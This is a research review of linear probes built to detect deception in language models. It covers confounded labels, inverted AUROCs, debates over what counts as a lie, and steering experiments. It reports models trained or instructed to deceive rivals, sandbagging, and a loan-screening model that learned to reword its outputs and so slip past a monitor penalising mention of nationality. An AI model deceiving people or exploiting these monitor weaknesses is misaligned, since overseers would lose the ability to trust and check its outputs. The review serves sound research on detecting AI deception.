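A probe with an AUROC of 1.00 on a large, balanced test set separates the two classes perfectly. Even if no text baseline comes close, this doesn't show that the model represents honesty unless the label stands for honesty and nothing else. Often the label also stands for something else, and the probe can score perfectly by detecting that instead of lying. A probe can also have a very low score even though the model's activations contain the truth.

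### When two labels coincide

Suppose a model gives 1,000 replies, half under an instruction to be honest and half under an instruction to deceive, and it always obeys. The labels "received the deceptive instruction" and "lied" are then identical. Metrics such as accuracy, F1 and AUROC depend only on the labels and the probe's scores, so they are the same whichever label is used. More replies of this kind can't separate a lie detector from an instruction detector, because that requires replies on which the two labels differ.

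*The Truth Was Never Gone* measured how often these labels agree for several models. With the paper's standard instructions, they agreed in every trial for Gemma-2-9B but in only 78.5% of trials for Llama-3.1-8B, which often disobeyed the instructions. To get 25 replies on which the labels differ, a researcher needs about 500 replies if the labels agree 95% of the time and about 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time, and cannot get any if they always agree.

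*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) is another version of Natarajan, Jain and colleagues' study of targeted instruction pairs. It places the same factual statement after an honest and a deceptive instruction, so the truth of the reply doesn't depend on the instruction. It also leaves out the statement's last five tokens so that the probe has no access to the ending. But the label still coincides with everything else the instruction changes, including whether the prompt mentions deception.

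Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive. But the result fits equally well with probes that detect the prompt's theme, because the model didn't write any of the training replies.

### A game with a secret bit

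*The Truth Was Never Gone* examines the same problem in probes fitted only on cases where the model should tell the truth. In its game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a letter, using a code that changes randomly each trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal which bit the model reported.

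On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. Fitting a probe to predict one therefore produces exactly the same probe as fitting it to predict the other, which the paper calls "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth. Swapping the classes makes every correctly ranked pair of trials incorrect and every incorrect pair correct, so on rival trials

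AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

A probe that scores an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth therefore scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The low score doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

The paper compared these probes with others fitted on ally and rival trials together, where the two labels differ. The table gives AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials at each model's final layer.

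| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

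The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about 700 training examples, twice as many as the other probes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels. The prompt also contains the bit, so a probe could score well by detecting a copy of it in the activations.

In a harder version of the game, the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On a Gemma model with a deceptive instruction, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers. When the bit was stated, it was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe detects something the model computed, although no model in the harder game deceived reliably.

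Fitting a new probe for each condition can also mislead, because someone who looks only at those probes could mistake a change in the probe for a change in the model. In the paper, Llama-3.1-8B received 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes fitted separately for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe fitted on a reference wording had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, both probes classified every ally test trial correctly, but on rival trials the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

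However, keeping one probe isn't always better than fitting a new one. A probe fitted on stated bits had an AUROC as low as 0.282 on bits the model had to work out, where a newly fitted probe reached 1.000.

The paper recommends fitting truth probes on both truthful and deceptive contexts, and reporting one fixed probe's results alongside those of refitted probes. It also recommends varying the symbols that stand for each answer, accounting for differences between chat formats when choosing which token to probe, and reporting uncertainty for every score. The rate of deception should be reported separately for each true answer, which would show that the last two models in the table have rates near 50% because they ignore the bit, not because they occasionally deceive. The main practical obstacle is that people monitoring a model they have never caught lying have no labelled deception to fit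 a probe on.

### An AUROC well below 0.5

If a probe's AUROC is far below 0.5, its scores do contain information about the label, but in reverse.

Transfer tests in 2026 used datasets from Apollo Research and five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on role-play dialogues had AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273 when tested on sandbagging answers. The test set had 420 deceptive and 512 honest replies. Random scores on that set would typically have an AUROC within 0.02 of 0.5, so luck can't explain the result. Reversing the probes' scores would give AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.84.

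The two datasets look very different, since one contains free-form dialogue and the other multiple-choice answers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote all the replies and the small models only processed them, so the tests don't show what happens inside the small models when they lie themselves.

A probe's ranking can reverse on new data even if the signal it was meant to find is intact. Suppose its score adds two independent features, one related to lying and one to style, and in the training data each is one standard deviation higher in deceptive replies than in honest ones. The AUROC is 0.84. In new data, the lying feature behaves as before, but the style feature is two standard deviations lower in deceptive replies. The AUROC falls to 0.31, although the lying feature alone would give 0.76. Reversing the probe would raise its AUROC to 0.69, but only because of the style feature, since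 the reversed probe would treat a higher value of the lying feature as evidence of honesty.

Like style, obedience to instructions can affect a real probe's score. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the correct one breaks it. For example, when the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.032 and 0.393. The lowest score came from the probe with the most training data, about 130,000 replies.

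The inversion from role-play to sandbagging also depends on details of the method. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this transfer on Llama-3.1-8B and found an AUROC of 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the five-model tests. They probed layer 15 of 32, while the other tests used roughly layer 9. A probe they trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869, so the activations contained information about sandbagging, but the direction learned by the role-play probe captured little of it.

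Reversing the scores is legitimate if the researcher chooses the sign without using the test labels, for example by using separate labelled examples of the same kind. A few examples are enough when the inversion is this strong. At an AUROC of 0.157, a majority vote over nine independent pairs of deceptive and honest replies would choose the right sign more than 99% of the time, and at 0.273 about 93% of the time. But a researcher with labelled examples can also train a new probe. In the five-model tests, probes trained on sandbagging data had AUROCs of at least 0.99 on held-out sandbagging answers.

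Choosing the sign of a probe that scores better on the test set uses the test labels. The score after reversing the sign can still show that the activations contain information related to the label, provided the chance baseline allows for the choice of sign. It doesn't show that the probe would have worked as a monitor, because its users wouldn't have known to reverse it.

A sign chosen on one dataset can also be wrong for another. Apollo Research built one probe from the question "Are you being deceptive?", answered "Yes" and "No", and reversed the probe's direction because of results in its own tests. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this probe on false answers given in role-play. Its AUROC was 0.196 when the true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and 0.655 when both true and false answers followed the role-play prompt. With either sign, the probe scores below chance (0.5)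 on one of these tests.

### When probes are more accurate than the model's answers

A probe sometimes identifies the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. An early interpretation was that the model knew the truth and said something else. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models by current standards. They compared the models' own answers with those of linear probes on three sets of factual questions. For GPT-J, the accuracies were:

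| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe | Combination |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, science questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

If a model's outputs misreported what it represents internally, many disagreements between the probe and the outputs should pair a confidently correct probe with a confidently wrong output. Liu and colleagues found many such cases only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the output was confident and wrong while the probe was uncertain, or the probe and the output were more accurate on different questions. They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers.

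The probes had also learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any. After fine-tuning on correct answers, GPT2-XL was more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ. Liu and colleagues thought better prompts could also change the results, especially on CREAK.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, later examined whether such probes detect correctness at all. Lu had four models with up to 14 billion parameters answer questions about mathematics and film actors, then asked each model whether its answers were correct. Because the models usually judge their answers correctly, Lu looked at cases where a model confidently rejected a correct answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one.

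One direction in the study was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones, fitted without using the model's judgements. When Lu took this direction from one subject and applied it to the disagreements in the other, it still ranked the wrong but endorsed answers higher in all eight tests. Its AUROC for detecting correctness was between 0.13 and 0.43.

This is a problem for detecting factual errors, but perhaps not for detecting lies. Whether someone is lying depends on what they believe, and a model's judgement of its own answer may be closer to a belief than correctness is. Lu cautions that the judgement could also reflect commitment to an answer already given. The tests used only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so they don't show how often judgement and correctness conflict in ordinary use.

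### What would count as a lie?

Researchers need to know what the model believes before they can label a reply as a lie, and also what it is trying to achieve before they can label the reply as strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently label this way.

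A strategy and a habit can produce the same behaviour. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It may want to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues describe a model that received rewards for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The same text could have come from a plan to fool the monitor or from a habit of harsher wording.

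Role-play makes labels ambiguous too. In one scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a Secret Service agent, and the president asks the agent about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer and described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

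A prompt can also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. By contrast, asking it to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. If researchers treat Gemini's answer in a neutral context as its belief, "I am Qwen" counts as a lie. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had changed the belief, which would make the answer honest.

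Using the model's written reasoning to label lies avoids some of this ambiguity, but it mislabels as honest any deception that the model doesn't write down. Cooney and colleagues, who used such labels, point out that showing a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases whose lies are already detectable in some setting. A probe's results on these cases may not carry over to lies that nobody can detect yet.

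*The Truth Was Never Gone* cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who object to reading probe outputs as beliefs at all. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with simple true and false statements, then tested them on negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. Researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and the true statements among those may also be the ones that are commonly believed or found in textbooks.

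Training without labels doesn't solve this. Contrast-consistent search requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1, but the probabilities that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and that it isn't also add up to 1. The method also rewards confidence, however unsure the model is. A probe's penalty is 0.16 if it gives a claim 0.6 and its negation 0.4, but only 0.0001 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The probe's probabilities therefore can't be the model's degrees of belief.

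Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question that existing probes haven't answered. A system that only predicts text might benefit from tracking what is true, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies.

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested truth probes on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that isn't false. For example, the misleading answer to a question about what hippos eat is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on single statements flagged 84% of lies, 54% of misleading answers and 23% of honest ones. A probe trained on short dialogues flagged 84%, 74% and 7%, respectively.

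Berger treats the higher rate for misleading answers as progress, and for a deception monitor it is. But a probe that detected only falsehood would flag none of these answers. The dialogue probe may have learned to detect answers that don't fit the question, which would make it more useful but weaken the claim that it detects truth.

### Evidence that a score alone can't give

Researchers can support a stronger claim by testing cases where the competing explanations predict different results. Von Klinski and colleagues did this by placing true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of the Did-You-Lie probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. They then trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including cases where the prompt required a wrong answer. Its AUROC was 0.980 with separate prompts and 0.976 with the shared prompt.

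The new probe also scored 1.000 on the formatting test, but it was trained to separate truth from obedience. The role-play result is better evidence because the training data contained no role-play. Other confounders may remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for known confounders but had an AUROC of only 0.171 with the shared role-play prompt.

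In another matched comparison, Goyal and colleagues test probes on replies that all deny knowing an answer, so a probe can't identify the lies just by detecting denial. The labels depend on what the model answered under neutral prompts. A probe could still do well by recognising easy questions, since a model is more likely to know the answers to those.

Transfer to new settings makes some shortcuts less plausible as explanations for a probe's score. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even after the honest prompts were padded to the length of the lying ones. English words can't explain this result, but the lying prompts still differed from the honest ones in content, so a probe that detects instructions to lie could transfer just as well. Lu's results show the same limit, because the signal that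 transferred best between mathematics and films followed the model's own judgement rather than correctness.

Yoo and Skapars offer more direct evidence that different kinds of deception share some structure. They broke role-play activations into 100 components and trained probes on only some of them. Probes that used about 14 components, chosen with sandbagging labels, had an AUROC of 0.832 on sandbagging, compared with 0.606 for the full activations. Because the choice relied on those labels, 0.832 is an upper limit on what a user could expect. When a language model chose components without the labels, from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, the AUROC was 0.662.

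Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. Yoo and Skapars cite Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that mediates whether a model refuses a request. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested its probes' directions by adding them to activations. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the direction that perfectly decoded the bit made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

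In the instructed Gemma model, the probe fitted only on ally trials predicted the truth much less well, but its direction had a stronger effect on the answers. Applying that direction at different strengths produced truthful answers in 16% to 93% of trials where the bit was 1, compared with 37% to 52% for the better predictor. So a direction that predicts the truth well isn't necessarily one the model uses to choose its answer. The experiment also can't show that the ally-only direction represents the truth, because applying the same push on every trial could simply favour the answer "1".
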